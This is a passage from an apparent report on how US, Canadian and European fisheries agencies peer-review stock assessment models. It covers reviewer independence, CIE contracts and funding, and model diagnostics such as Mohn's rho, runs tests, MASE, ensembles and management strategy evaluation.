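In a desk review, a reviewer who misunderstands part of the assessment report cannot ask the analysts about it. The reviewers also do not write a joint summary, so the SSC has to work out for itself how serious their disagreements are. A hybrid review lets reviewers question the analysts, but it still leaves the SSC to judge the disagreements.

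The steering committee had these concerns in August 2025, when it agreed to keep the desk review only as a last resort and to look into adding a conversation with the analysts. The hybrid was missing from the January tree but appeared in the May one. Meanwhile, SEDAR had planned a desk review for sandbar sharks. The National Marine Fisheries Service's *Fisheries of the Caribbean, Gulf and Atlantic; Southeast Data, Assessment, and Review* (2026) announced a public data workshop in April, followed by an assessment outside SEDAR and then the desk review.

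SEDAR cancelled a review workshop on Caribbean spiny lobster, scheduled for August 2025, when the CIE's contract was not approved. The Caribbean council's SSC reviewed the assessment instead.

SEDAR may change these arrangements again fairly soon. The committee moved some operational details into appendices, which it can revise without reopening the main procedures. The July 2026 agenda included those appendices and the independence of the reviewers whom cooperators appoint (SEDAR, 2026).

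### Other designs in the Pacific and the Northeast

On the West Coast, the Pacific Fishery Management Council uses Stock Assessment Review (STAR) panels, which its Scientific and Statistical Committee (SSC) oversees with two federal science centers. An SSC member usually chairs the panel, which also includes outside reviewers. The National Marine Fisheries Service's *Magnuson-Stevens Act Provisions; National Standard 2* (2016) explains that the panels review benchmark assessments early in the management process so that the council can use their recommendations when it sets limits. An SSC subcommittee normally reviews updates and assessments with less data, although a panel can review those too.

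STAR panels share terms of reference, which the council updates with the federal agency, whereas SEDAR's cooperators approve separate terms for each assessment. Shared terms should make reviews of different stocks easier to compare, but separate terms make it easier to address what is unusual about a particular stock. One problem with the Pacific system, which participants reported in an evaluation by the Pacific Fishery Management Council (2026), is that later meetings sometimes reopened questions that earlier ones had settled.

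The Pacific Fishery Management Council is also trying to involve the public more, while SEDAR is making public meetings optional. In June 2026 the council asked for workshops before update assessments as well as full ones, and for a plan to show stakeholders the results before the STAR panel meets. Its *Stock Assessment Process Review and Proposed Process Revisions* (2026) lists these requests among the priorities for 2027.

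The Northeast divides its assessments into a research track, for developing models, and a management track, for updating them and giving advice. An Assessment Oversight Panel sets the level of review for each update based on what the analysts plan to change. An update with few changes can go straight to the SSC, while larger changes need a separate peer review. The analysts therefore don't decide how closely their own work is reviewed. In the Southeast, they work for the agency that negotiates the review.

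But in January 2026 the Northeast Region Coordinating Council, which runs the system for the federal agency, two regional councils and an interstate commission, decided to keep both the oversight panel and the committee that steers the research track on hold until the end of the year. The purpose was to simplify the assessment process, according to NRCC (2026). The council's list of decisions does not mention who will set the level of review in the meantime.

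The Northeast has also used a research track to examine state-space models in general, rather than a model for one stock. Many older assessment models assume that, apart from recruitment, the population follows the model's equations exactly, and they treat most of the mismatch with the data as measurement error. A state-space model also lets the population vary at random, for example because more fish die in one year than the equations predict. It then estimates how much of the variation in the data comes from real changes in the stock and how much from measurement error. Scientists have to decide when to include this extra variation for any stock they assess, so it makes sense to study the question once for many stocks.

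The review rules for the Western Pacific include a similar distinction. CIE reviewers first examine a new assessment method, and a separate panel reviews its application to a stock. Updates that only add data get a third, lighter review. This division would suit models of algorithmic efficiency, because a type of model might be sound in general while the version a regulator wanted to use fit the available data poorly.

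After a class of model has been reviewed, someone still has to decide which stocks should use it. Northeast scientists have long used a program called ASAP, and the newer Woods Hole Assessment Model (WHAM) can fit state-space models. In January 2026 the coordinating council was still discussing the move from ASAP to WHAM. It put the question on the May agenda and asked for a proposal that would account for the assessment workload.

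## Who the reviewers are and what keeps them independent

Many of the outside reviewers in the American processes come from the Center for Independent Experts (CIE), which NOAA Fisheries set up in 1998 to check the science behind its own decisions. The agency pays a contractor to run the CIE and tries to keep the reviewers apart from anyone with a stake in the result. ICES instead invites external experts and an external chair to a benchmark workshop, where they discuss the model with the scientists who assess the stock. Fishing companies and campaign groups can attend too.

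### How the CIE works

A CIE review starts with a request to the agency's Office of Science and Technology, which sets out the terms of reference and the expertise needed. The contractor then picks the reviewers, often from outside the United States. They either work from documents or attend a panel meeting, and each writes a separate report. According to NOAA Fisheries' *CIE Peer Reviews*, the CIE's technical team checks the reports, and the office confirms that they address every term of reference before they are made public. About 70% of the reviewers' expertise is in stock assessment, 23% in protected species and 7% in other subjects.

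NOAA Fisheries has no role in selecting reviewers or approving the content of their reports, according to its catalogue entry for the programme, *CIE Peer Reviews* (2014). The agency can therefore object that a reviewer skipped a question, but not that an answer was wrong.

NOAA, the fisheries agency's parent body, has a conflict-of-interest policy for reviewers from outside government. It defines a conflict as an interest, usually financial, that could seriously impair a reviewer's objectivity or give someone an unfair competitive advantage. Jobs, consulting work, shares, research grants and financial ties to NOAA can count, as can the interests of a reviewer's spouse, employer or business partners. The interest must be current, so a pending job application is a conflict but a job the reviewer has left normally is not. Strong public opinions are a source of bias but do not usually disqualify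 a reviewer.

Reviewers also may not take part in a review whose main purpose is to evaluate their own work or their employer's. This rule would make it harder for a regulator to find reviewers for a model of algorithmic efficiency, because many people who know how developers train their models work for those developers.

NOAA can allow a reviewer with a conflict of interest if it cannot find anyone else with comparable knowledge and it promptly discloses the conflict. The NOAA office that manages or commissions the review decides this jointly with the agency's lawyers. In these cases, the agency may have some say over who reviews its work, even though the contractor selects the reviewers.

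### Money and volume in 2025 and 2026

The CIE produced 528 reports from 1999 to 2011, about 41 a year, according to *Comparison of Scientific Review Processes* (Michaels and Shivlani, 2011). Michaels worked in the NOAA office that oversees the programme, and Shivlani worked for the CIE.

Contract records give a rough idea of the current volume of review work. The current contract, with NTVI Solutions, runs from September 2024 to September 2029 and has a ceiling of $6.7 million. NOAA Fisheries had committed $2.8 million by June 2026, according to Federal Compass' *Center of Experts (CIE) Independent External Peer Reviews*. It placed six orders in 2025, worth about $1.05 million, and another six by 1 June 2026, worth about $1.15 million. The $2.8 million total is slightly ahead of an even rate of spending over the five years.

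In July 2025 the agency ordered a review of the Atlantic menhaden assessment for $68,667 (GovContractFinder, *B-Task Order 7 CIE Review*, 2025) and a review of a recreational fishing survey for $58,657 (GovContractFinder, *B-CIE INDEPENDENT EXTERNAL PEER Task Order 6*, 2025). If every review cost about as much as these two, the 2025 orders would have paid for 15 to 18 reviews. The true number could be quite different, because some orders exceeded $400,000 and may have covered more than reviews.

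From 16 to 18 June 2026, the programme was due to hold two reviews at the same time in Alaska's fisheries, one of the sablefish assessment (NOAA's *North Pacific Fishery Management Council; Public Meeting* (2026)) and one of the plan for putting observers and electronic monitoring on boats (NOAA's *North Pacific Fishery Management Council; Public Meeting* (2026)).

But a council cannot count on getting a review. SEDAR lost its 2025 workshop on Caribbean spiny lobster to a contract problem, and its steering committee's July 2026 agenda included a process for prioritising CIE reviews (SEDAR, 2026). The programme's budget also depends on NOAA Fisheries, whose funding is in dispute. In January 2026 congressional leaders agreed on a spending bill that largely rejected President Trump's proposed cuts to the agency, according to Saving Seafood (2026). He has since proposed a 41% cut for the 2027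 fiscal year (SeafoodSource, *Trump proposes 41 percent cut to NOAA Fisheries budget*).

### Separate reviewers or an open meeting

The main argument for using separate reviewers is credibility. If a new model halves a catch limit, fishermen may suspect the agency's scientists of wanting that result, and if it doubles the limit, campaigners may suspect industry influence. A reviewer from another country who has no stake in the fishery is harder to dismiss. Michaels and Shivlani recommend external reviewers when science is influential, complex, new or controversial, and when people consider the local experts biased. NOAA Fisheries credits the CIE with improving stakeholders' trust, but gives no supporting figures.

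Supporters of open panels reply that outsiders may not know enough about the data. An outside reviewer can see that catch rates rose in a certain year but might not know, as a skipper might, that the fleet bought new sonar. In parliamentary testimony published by openparliament.ca, an official from Canada's fisheries department gave the example of a commercial fisherman who collects data with government scientists. The department's policy allows such a person to take part in a review because of their expertise, and the department also seeks out Indigenous knowledge holders.

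Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Policy on observers in science peer review meetings* sets separate rules for people who only want to watch. They must normally apply at least 30 days ahead and sign a declaration that they will follow a code of conduct. The office organising the review decides whether to admit them.

The 2026 jack mackerel meeting in Lima supports both arguments. Industry representatives knew why their boats had become more efficient, which catch records alone could not have shown. But nearly everyone there belonged to a delegation with an interest in the stock. Chile may have had the better argument about how to correct the catch rates, but an outsider would find it hard to tell whether that was why it won.

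Open meetings are also supposed to make the result easier to accept. Consultants who evaluated the review process for the Pacific Fishery Management Council spoke to nearly 40 participants, several of whom said early conversations with scientists built trust and reduced later disputes. This evidence is fairly weak, because it consists of opinions and the first version of the evaluation contained five false citations. The consultants blamed these on AI tools and poor checking. They also found that some of their quotations were paraphrases, which they corrected or removed in the revised version.

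Some participants complained that they could not tell whether scientists had used their comments. Attending a meeting does not guarantee influence, and the complaints from ICES's observers suggest that people who attend can still be surprised.

In June 2026 the Pacific council nevertheless asked for another representative of its Groundfish Advisory Subpanel, or someone the subpanel recommends, to take part in the review panel process (Pacific Fishery Management Council, 2026).

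The two designs can be combined. Three CIE reviewers and one member of the Chesapeake Bay's stock assessment committee reviewed the bay's 2026 blue crab assessment, according to the Chesapeake Bay Program's *Summary Report of the Chesapeake Bay Blue Crab Stock Assessment Peer Review*. This gave outsiders the majority while including someone who knew the fishery. It seems better than either design alone, provided that the local member did not help build the model.

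### When reviewers help to build the model

Reviewers' powers vary by system. SEDAR's reviewers judge a finished assessment, whereas ICES's external experts can propose changes while the group is still choosing the model.

Involving reviewers early helps because analysts may have no time to fix a serious fault found at the end, but it also makes the reviewers less independent. If an external expert suggests that natural mortality should vary with age, and the group rebuilds the model that way, she is partly judging her own idea when she writes her report. One of the peer review standards Michaels and Shivlani list is that reviewers must not have contributed to the work they review. Applied strictly, this would prevent a reviewer from assessing a model once the analysts had adopted one of her suggestions.

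One solution is to use different people at different stages. Michaels and Shivlani describe a review of red snapper, a controversial stock, in which CIE reviewers took part in separate reviews of the data, the methods and the finished assessment. The CIE also rotates its experts so that they do not return to work they have already reviewed. At ICES, the oversight group and the Advisory Committee provide a second check, but only after the workshop has done the detailed work.

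Another solution is to leave time between the outside review and the final decision, so that the agency's scientists can revise the model and a different body can judge the result. A CIE panel examined the assessment of eastern Bering Sea pollock in May 2025, and the scientists refined the model before the regional council's review process in September (NOAA Fisheries, *Eastern Bering Sea walleye pollock stock assessment*, 2025).

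### A small field

Both solutions need plenty of qualified people, and the field is small. Michaels and Shivlani say that highly independent reviewers can be hard to recruit because so few people have the necessary expertise, so the CIE often pays for foreign experts to travel. They accept that a reviewer may sometimes have to review the same science again. In the evaluation for the Pacific Fishery Management Council, interviewees repeatedly worried about "thin benches" and burnout among key reviewers. These sources don't count the people available, and a much smaller number of reviewers could have written the 528 reports.

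In the Northeast, the coordinating council advertises for reviewers. Its August 2026 notice, *Northeast Region Coordinating Council Seeks Peer Reviewers* (New England Fishery Management Council, 2026), asks for independent experts who can attend meetings lasting several days in Woods Hole, Massachusetts, and has no closing date. Applicants send their CVs to the New England council, which itself uses the assessments, so the separation is much less complete than the CIE's.

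Reviewers' roles can overlap, as they did on the panel that met there in June 2026. The panel reviewed the assessments of Georges Bank haddock and Atlantic herring (Merrick, Barrett and colleagues, 2026, *June 2026 Management Track Peer Review Panel Report*). Its chair, Richard Merrick, had retired from NOAA Fisheries. The other members were a scientist from Canada's fisheries department and two university scientists, including Lisa Kerr.

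Merrick and Kerr also had links to the New England council's SSC. The Northeast Region Coordinating Council's *Report for August 2025 NRCC Meeting* (2025) lists Merrick as a member, and Kerr attended a 2026 committee meeting, according to the New England Fishery Management Council (2026).

This isn't necessarily improper, and other regions deliberately put SSC members on review panels, who can then explain to the committee what the panel concluded and why. But the second check is worth less if the same people judge a model twice. The evaluation found that the same people were sometimes involved when the Pacific council's SSC reopened questions that a review panel had settled.

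Reviewers and analysts also tend to share methods. NOAA's policy does not normally count it as a conflict of interest if a reviewer's publications form part of the technical basis for the work under review. A stricter rule might exclude most qualified reviewers. But a reviewer who has spent years using a program such as ASAP or SPiCT may accept the same assumptions as the analysts who use it.

The people who design reviews can come from the same circle. The advisory group for Ocean Science Trust's *Scientific Peer Review* (2017), guidance for California's fisheries, included the CIE's lead coordinator and a NOAA fisheries scientist. Such connections make shared blind spots more likely, but they are not evidence that any reviewer missed a fault because of one. The group also included an economist, and people from neighbouring fields may be more willing to question what specialists take for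 granted.

### Questions, money and code

A review also depends on what the agency asks. The CIE's reviewers answer the terms of reference independently, but the request that contains those terms comes from the agency's side. The June 2026 panel in Woods Hole had to decide, among other things, whether each assessment was technically sufficient to judge the stock's status and provide catch advice. A model could pass that test even if a better one existed. Michaels and Shivlani recommend leaving room for a broad evaluation, so that reviewers can raise problems nobody asked about. At SEDAR, the cooperators approve the terms, which is a further safeguard.

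The contractor also has a reason to keep the agency happy. Michaels and Shivlani judged the CIE's performance partly by surveys of client satisfaction, and its main client is the agency whose science it reviews. Publishing each reviewer's report separately offers some protection, because a scientist who approves a poor model does so in public and the contractor cannot hide one reviewer's objections in a joint summary.

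The reviewers' dependence on the analysts' code is harder to fix. The Woods Hole panel had two days of meetings for two assessments, which is too little time for reviewers to build their own model of either stock. To test a different assumption, reviewers usually have to ask the analysts to rerun the model. Outsiders who rerun an assessment from ICES's online archive may find a wrong setting, but if the code contains a mistake in the equations, they will get the same wrong answer. Someone would have to write a second model to find that mistake, and SEDAR does not allow its review panels to write one.

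## The tests a model must face

Reviewers who have two days and no model of their own depend on diagnostics, which are tests of whether a fitted model has technical faults, fits its data or predicts new data. The analysts run the tests and the panel interprets the results. *A cookbook for using model diagnostics in integrated stock assessments* (Carvalho, Winker and colleagues, 2021) sets out a recommended order for the common tests. SEDAR has listed it among the reference documents for one of its reviews.

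"A cookbook for using model diagnostics in integrated stock assessments" describes tests of whether a model converges, fits the data, gives consistent estimates when recent years are removed, and predicts observations that were held back. It applies them to real assessments of shortfin mako sharks in the North Atlantic and hake off the Pacific coast of North America. The hake assessment has a scientific survey and decades of data on fish ages, while the mako assessment relies on catch rates and fish lengths from longline fleets.

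### Convergence

The search for the best-fitting parameter values is like walking downhill in fog. The program stops where the ground is flat, which may be a hollow on the hillside instead of the valley floor. A panel can check several things:

- The gradient is the slope where the search stopped. It should be very small, typically 0.0001 or less, although some sound models have larger ones.
- The Hessian matrix describes how the ground curves around that point. It should be "positive definite", which means the ground rises in every direction. Otherwise the program cannot calculate proper margins of error.
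- No parameter should be stuck at the edge of its permitted range, and no two should be so closely correlated (above about 0.95) that the data cannot separate them.

Analysts then "jitter" the model by restarting the search many times from different starting values. If any restart finds a better fit, the original search stopped too early. All 200 restarts of the hake model converged, 196 on the original answer. With the mako model, 131 of the 200 failed to converge. None of the other 69 beat the original fit, so Carvalho and colleagues found no evidence against it. This is weak reassurance, because most restarts produced no answer.

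Jittering is slow, so the cookbook puts it last. None of these checks shows that a model's assumptions are right, because a model with the wrong natural mortality rate can still converge.

### Residuals and the runs test

A residual is the gap between an observation and the model's value for it. Reviewers look at the size and order of the residuals. They commonly measure size with the root mean square error, where a value up to 0.3 suggests a reasonably precise fit to an abundance index. They check order with the runs test, which counts unbroken sequences of residuals with the same sign.

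Suppose a model's estimates are too low in the first five years of a survey and too high in the next five. The errors form two runs, or unbroken stretches of the same sign, whereas a random order would give six on average. Random order would produce only two runs less than 1% of the time, which is below the usual cutoff of 5%, so the model fails.

In the mako assessment, 10 of 11 data series passed. The lengths from one fleet failed, at 4%, because the residuals kept the same sign for several years. A panel should not give much weight to a single failure like this, because even a correct model would have about a 43% chance of failing at least one of the 11 tests if they were independent.

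A close fit can also be a sign of overfitting, which means adding more parameters than the data can support. Kell (2021), in *Validation of alternative stock assessment hypotheses*, points out that analysts can remove a pattern in the residuals this way. In the hake model, when analysts removed the age data but let recruitment vary freely each year, the error in fitting the survey fell from 34.2% to 0.3%. The margins of error on recruitment became very wide, because the model was adjusting recruitment to match every fluctuation in the survey.

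### Conflict between data sources

A likelihood profile shows which data determine an estimate and whether they agree. Analysts usually profile R0, the average number of recruits in an unfished stock, because it sets the scale of the population. They fix R0 at one value, refit the rest of the model, record how well it fits each data source, and repeat for a range of values. A source whose fit barely changes across that range contains little information about the size of the stock. If two sources fit best at very different values of R0, they conflict.

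In the mako profiles, two of the catch-rate series fit best at different values of R0, and the length data fit best at a much higher value than the catch rates did. The final estimate was partly a compromise between these values. An analyst can remove such a conflict by giving one source less weight, but Carvalho and colleagues warn that this treats the symptom. The cause may be an assumption elsewhere in the model, which the profile does not identify.

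Another test uses a simplified version of the model, called an age-structured production model. Analysts drop the age and length data, set recruitment to the average expected for the stock's size, and fit the model only to the abundance indices, taking the catches as known. If this version still reproduces the indices, fishing explains most of the stock's rises and falls, and the indices contain information about the stock's absolute size.

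The stripped-down hake model gave a different history from the full one, probably because occasional very large year classes drive that stock. A model of a lightly fished stock can also fail the test without being wrong, because the catches were too small to affect the stock. IATTC's *Using diagnostics to fix and eliminate models when constructing an ensemble* describes the criterion for failing as either "visual and subjective" or based on confidence bounds.

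### Sensitivity, plausibility and bridging

In a sensitivity run, analysts change an assumption and see how much the result changes. For the mako stock, Kell tried a low-productivity version, in which he cut growth and natural mortality by 10% and delayed maturity by two years, and a high-productivity version with changes in the other direction. The result is worrying if a defensible change in an assumption changes the stock's estimated status from healthy to overfished.

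Changing one assumption at a time can miss combinations that matter. For example, low natural mortality with high steepness can give much the same stock status as high natural mortality with low steepness. Steepness is the recruitment expected when a stock is down to 20% of its unfished biomass, as a share of unfished recruitment. Analysts also choose the range of values to test, and a narrow range can make a fragile model look robust.

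Reviewers also ask whether the modelled fish behave like real ones. ICES's multispecies working group reviews models that cover several species and supply estimates of natural mortality to ordinary assessments. Under its criteria, natural mortality should fall with age in most groups, and modelled diets should roughly match the contents of real stomachs. If the model's projections matter, every group should survive a simulation without fishing, and the system should stabilise in the last 20 years or so of an 80- to 100-year run. A model that fails these checks is suspect even if it fits the data well. But the checks depend on reviewers' expectations, which may be wrong if a stock has really changed.

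When analysts propose a new model, they use a bridging analysis to connect it to the old one. They start with the approved model and make one change at a time, rerunning the model after each, until they reach the new version. The panel can then see which change moved the estimate. In ICES's *Workshop on the re-evaluation of management plan for the Icelandic cod stock*, analysts changed how fishing mortality could vary over time and brought older fish into the survey data. Together, the changes lowered the biomass estimates for the last three years compared with the 2020 assessment.

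The size of each step can depend on the order of the steps. For example, in the simple formula from the first section, the starting stock is the catch minus net growth, divided by the fall in the index. The catch is 40,000 tonnes. The old model assumes no growth and a 20% fall, and the new one assumes growth of 20,000 tonnes and a 25% fall.

| Order of changes | Old model | After first change | New model |
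|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, then index | 200,000 t | 100,000 t | 80,000 t |
| Index, then growth | 200,000 t | 160,000 t | 80,000 t |

The index correction appears to remove 20,000 tonnes when the changes are made in the first order and 40,000 in the second. A panel that wants to know which change matters most should ask for results from more than one order.

### Mohn's rho

Retrospective analysis tests whether estimates hold up as new data arrive. Analysts delete the last year of data, refit the model and note its estimate for the final year that remains. They then delete another year and repeat, usually five times. Each shortened run is a "peel". Mohn's rho is the average relative gap between the peels and the full run:

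ρ = (1/h) × Σ (X₍T−t₎ − X̂₍T−t₎) / X̂₍T−t₎, for t = 1 to h

Here T is the last year of the full data and h is the number of peels. X₍T−t₎ is the estimate for year T−t from the run that ends in that year, and X̂₍T−t₎ is the full run's estimate for the same year.

Suppose five peels give a spawning stock biomass of 120, 115, 130, 110 and 125 thousand tonnes, and the full run gives 100 for each of those years. The relative gaps are 0.20, 0.15, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.25, so rho, their average, is 0.20. In each of those years the model would have overestimated the stock, and managers would probably have set the catch limit too high. If the newest estimate has the same bias, a reported 100,000 tonnes is really about 83,000.

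In 2015, Hurtado-Ferro and colleagues proposed a rule of thumb that a rho for SSB is acceptable between −0.15 and 0.20 for longer-lived species, and between −0.22 and 0.30 for shorter-lived ones. The example is therefore at the limit for a long-lived fish and well within it for a short-lived one. ASMFC (2024), an interstate commission on the US Atlantic coast, separates the two groups at a maximum age of 15 years.

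Rho is an average, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Peels that are 40% too high and 40% too low give a rho of zero. ASMFC therefore also counts the peels that fall outside the full run's confidence interval. The warning level is two of the three most recent peels for short-lived species and three of the five most recent for long-lived ones. The standard number of peels is five at ICES and seven at the federal science center in the Northeast.

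In Europe, this test is often the main one for accepting or rejecting a model. ICES held its *Workshop on catch forecasts from biased assessments* in November 2019 to agree guidelines for assessments with retrospective bias. Its *Interbenchmark protocol on Faroese demersal stocks (IBPFAR 2022)* applied the resulting guidance to three stocks. If the peels again fell outside the 95% confidence interval and rho fell outside the guidelines, ICES would switch to a simpler fallback method.

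The model for hake off Spain and Portugal had clearly bad retrospective results. ICES's *Southern Hake Retrospective Analysis* (2020) gives a Mohn's rho for spawning stock biomass of −0.28 in 2017, −0.30 in 2018, −0.45 in 2019 and −0.56 in 2020. Model runs that left out the most recent years of data underestimated the stock by a growing margin. Analysts tried other versions of the model and concluded that unrecorded catch after 2010 was the most probable cause.

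Rho alone could not have identified that cause. The Index Based Methods Working Group's *Draft Index Based Methods Peer Review Report* (2020) describes simulated stocks in which either missing catch or an unnoticed rise in natural mortality produced a rho of about 0.5, though the two problems need different remedies. Legault (2020), in *Rose vs. Rho*, compares two responses, neither of which identifies the source of the pattern. Adjusting the latest estimate by rho is quick, while building a set of models that don't show the pattern takes much longer.

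A low rho can also be misleading. A model that always estimated the stock at 100,000 tonnes, regardless of the survey data, would have a rho of zero. Kell notes more generally that ignoring the data is the best way to remove a retrospective pattern.

### Predicting observations

Hindcast cross-validation addresses that problem by testing forecasts of measured quantities. Analysts again remove recent years of data, then use the model fitted to the remaining data, along with the actual catches, to predict the next survey index or catch rate. They compare the prediction with the observation they held back.

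The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) compares these errors with those of a naive forecast that next year's value will be the same as this year's:

MASE = Σ |forecast − observation| / Σ |observation − previous observation|

Suppose an index runs 100, 90, 99, 108, 100. The naive forecasts are wrong by 10, 9, 9 and 8, an average of 9. If the model predicts 94, 96, 103 and 106 for the last four years, its errors are 4, 3, 5 and 6, an average of 4.5. MASE is 4.5 divided by 9, or 0.5, so the model's errors are on average half as large as the naive forecast's. A value above 1 would mean the model did worse than the naive forecast. In practice, analysts calculate the errors on a logarithmic scale.

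A model's MASE depends partly on how much the series varies. The model predicted the steadiest mako catch-rate series with an average error of 0.09 and a more variable one with an average error of 0.13. The steadier series still had the worse MASE, 0.89 against 0.76, because the naive forecast also predicted it well. Short series are also a problem. The MASE of 3.27 for one fleet's fish lengths was based on only two observations.

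*Empirical validation of integrated stock assessment models to ensuring risk equivalence* (Kell, Mosqueira and colleagues, 2024) argues that scientists should validate models against data that exist independently of the model, such as survey indices and catch rates, because nobody can observe spawning stock biomass (SSB) or fishing mortality. Retrospective analysis compares two estimates from the same model, so both can be wrong.

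This is a good argument, but predicting an index is easier than getting the size of the stock right. In the first section's example, one model estimated that 160,000 tonnes remained in the sea with no growth, and the other estimated 80,000 tonnes with growth of 20,000 tonnes a year. If boats catch 40,000 tonnes again, both models predict a 25% fall in the index, and a hindcast cannot separate them. If the catch drops to 20,000 tonnes, the first model predicts a 12.5% fall and the second predicts no change. The test therefore works best when catches have varied. It can also reward a model for predicting catch rates that improved sonar has inflated.

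### One albacore stock, 1,440 models

Kell and colleagues applied rho and MASE to a large set of models that the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission had developed for albacore tuna. The data consist of catches, fish lengths and the catch rates of longline boats, and they contain too little information to settle seven of the models' assumptions. The commission therefore built a model for every combination of options for those assumptions.

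| Assumption | Options |
|---|---|
| Natural mortality, for young and adult fish | 5 |
| Steepness | 3 (0.7, 0.8 or 0.9) |
| Variability of recruitment | 2 |
| Weight on the length data | 3 |
| Assumed error in catch rates | 4 |
| Yearly gain in fishing efficiency | 2 (0% or 1%) |
| Whether longlines catch fewer of the largest fish | 2 |
| Total combinations | 1,440 |

The commission considered one combination the most plausible. When Kell and colleagues estimated the uncertainty within that model, they found fishing mortality close to FMSY and only a small chance that the stock was below its target. The full set of models gave a much wider range of results and tended to show a depleted stock that was being overfished. A manager who had seen only the favoured model and its margin of error would have been too confident.

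The favoured model also failed the rho test. The models that passed tended to be more pessimistic, with lower sustainable yields. The most influential assumptions included adult natural mortality and the relative weight given to catch rates and length data. The way a panel filters its models can therefore change the catch advice. Kell and colleagues want participants to agree on the procedure beforehand so that nobody can pick the test that gives the answer they want.

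The range also depends on human choices. The commission picked five options for natural mortality and two for fishing efficiency, and different options would have produced a different range.

### How often the tests catch a wrong model

Nobody knows which model of a real stock is right, so researchers simulate a stock, generate data from it, fit models with deliberate errors, and see which tests detect the errors.

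Carvalho, Punt and colleagues (2017), in *Can diagnostic tests help identify model misspecification in integrated stock assessments?*, tested diagnostics on deliberately wrong models of a simulated North Pacific striped marlin stock. One model set steepness at 0.70 when the true value was 0.87. Another used the same natural mortality for every age, although young fish died faster in the simulation. Others had the wrong selectivity (the pattern of sizes that the gear catches) or the wrong weights on the data.

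Residuals were easily the best way to detect errors in how the model linked the fish to the data, such as the wrong selectivity. Only the stripped-down production model was good at detecting errors in the model's biology. Retrospective analysis and likelihood profiles seldom detected either kind of error. A fifth test, which compared trends in the ages or sizes of the fish with trends in the abundance index, often rejected correct models.

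Kapur, Ducharme-Barth and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment for *Good practices, trade-offs, and precautions for model diagnostics in integrated stock assessments*. They created 96 sets of data from a cod-like stock under light or heavy fishing and three levels of recruitment variability, then fitted 16 models to each set, for 1,536 fits in all. The models contained up to four errors, in natural mortality, steepness, selectivity and maximum length. The researchers aimed to make each error just large enough to shift the final estimate of depletion, the stock's biomass relative to its unfished level, by about 10%. For natural mortality, that meant using roughly 0.19 or 0.21 instead of the true value of 0.20.

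The table gives the pass rates under heavy fishing and medium recruitment variability. Kapur and colleagues applied the later tests only to models that had converged.

| Test | Correct models that passed | Models with four errors that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | 100% | 69% |
| Mohn's rho for SSB | 100% | 100% |
| Runs test, survey index | 100% | 100% |
| Runs test, ages in the survey | 100% | 55% |
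| MASE, survey index | 62% | 45% |
| MASE, ages in the survey | 56% | 27% |
| MASE, lengths in the catch | 56% | 64% |

Each percentage is based on at most 16 models, so small differences mean little. But rho and the runs test on the survey index detected none of the wrong models here, while the runs test on fish ages detected almost half of them. A panel that checks only how well a model fits the survey could easily approve a bad one.

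Convergence was the best guide overall. Every correct model converged, but under heavy fishing only 50% to 69% of models with four errors did. Under light fishing, nearly all the wrong models converged too. Under light fishing with highly variable recruitment, 12 of the 16 correct models passed the rho test, as did 13 of the 16 with four errors.

The hindcast results show that MASE is a weak filter. Across the experiment, 66% of correct models passed, compared with 54% of models with four errors. If a panel started with equal numbers of each, keeping only the models that passed would raise the share of correct models from 50% to just 55%.

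The experiment may make the tests look worse than they are. The individual errors were small, and a panel might tolerate a 10% error in depletion. Recruitment also drove the simulated stock more than fishing did, which makes hindcasts less effective. But the models had 100 years of unbiased data, and few real assessments have data that good. The experiment did not include bad data, such as unreported catches, which might be easier or harder to detect.

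Both simulation studies support using several tests together. Carvalho and colleagues found in 2017 that a carefully chosen set of tests detected more of the wrong models without many more false alarms. In the later experiment, nearly all the models that failed several tests were wrong. Failing several tests is therefore strong evidence against a model, much stronger than passing a set of them is in its favour.

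Scientists disagree about how far to automate the decision to pass or fail a model. *1st Workshop on Improving the Risk Analysis for Tropical Tunas* (Maunder, Punt and colleagues, 2022) reports on a meeting that aimed to define and automate suitable tests. Kapur and colleagues discourage automatic pass or fail criteria for most tests, because the right threshold varies with the stock's biology and fishing history. They want analysts to combine the results with expert judgement. But expert judgement allows the selective choices that worry Kell and colleagues.

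A panel could get most of the benefit of both approaches by agreeing in advance which tests to run and what counts as a serious failure, then explaining in writing any decision to overrule the results. Regulators could do the same for models of algorithmic efficiency, provided they first used simulations to find out how often wrong models pass the tests.

### Ensembles and management strategy evaluation

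If several models remain plausible after testing, a panel can combine them in an ensemble. Kell and colleagues propose comparing the spread between models with the main model's margin of error. If the spread is smaller, the main model is enough. If it is larger, they prefer an ensemble, because any statement about the stock's condition then depends on which model is right. They would score each model 1 for every test it passes and 0 for every test it fails, and use the scores as weights.

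An ensemble reflects uncertainty better than a single model does, but its average can be hard to defend. Many of its members may be near copies of one another, and adding ten more versions with low natural mortality would move the average without any new evidence. The weights are also no more reliable than the tests used to set them, and Kapur and colleagues advise caution about using individual test results for this purpose.

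Averaging estimates can also hide the disagreement that matters. The harvest control rule in the first section allows a catch of 16,000 tonnes from a stock of 160,000 tonnes, and about 4,300 from a stock of 80,000. For the average of the two stocks, 120,000 tonnes, it allows 9,600. If the catch is set from that average and the lower estimate is right, boats would take 12% of the stock instead of the 5.3% the rule allows.

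Management strategy evaluation avoids having to decide which model is right. It tests the whole procedure for setting catches, from data to limit:

1. Scientists build several simulated stocks, called operating models, to represent different plausible views of the real one.
2. They generate catch and survey data from each, with realistic errors.
3. They apply a proposed procedure to those data and calculate a catch limit.
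4. They remove the catch from the simulated stock, move it forward a year and repeat.
5. They compare procedures by how much boats catch and how often the stock falls below a limit such as Blim.

Managers can then choose a procedure that works tolerably well in all the simulated stocks, including those in which the usual assessment is wrong. The procedure may not need an assessment model. It could raise or lower the limit as a survey index rises or falls. Kell and colleagues found that their 1,440 albacore models differed mainly in how productive the stock was at different sizes, how large it was, and how much it varied for reasons outside the model's main equations. They think a much smaller set of operating models could therefore be enough to develop such a rule. They also recommend testing it on less likely but more dangerous scenarios.

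Refitting the assessment model in every simulated year takes a lot of computing, so scientists sometimes add artificial errors to the simulated stock's true size instead. ICES did this for Icelandic cod. It made the errors persist from one year to the next because past assessments had overestimated or underestimated the stock for several years at a time. Persistent errors are more realistic than independent ones, but this method assumes that future errors will resemble past ones.

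The method still needs diagnostics, since scientists usually build the operating models by fitting assessment models to real data. If every operating model has the same fault, a procedure can do well in all of them and still fail in a real fishery. Kell and colleagues therefore recommend fully reviewing a procedure's performance after managers adopt it, though less often than scientists now run the assessments used to set catch limits.

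## Acceptance, rejection and the fallback when a model fails

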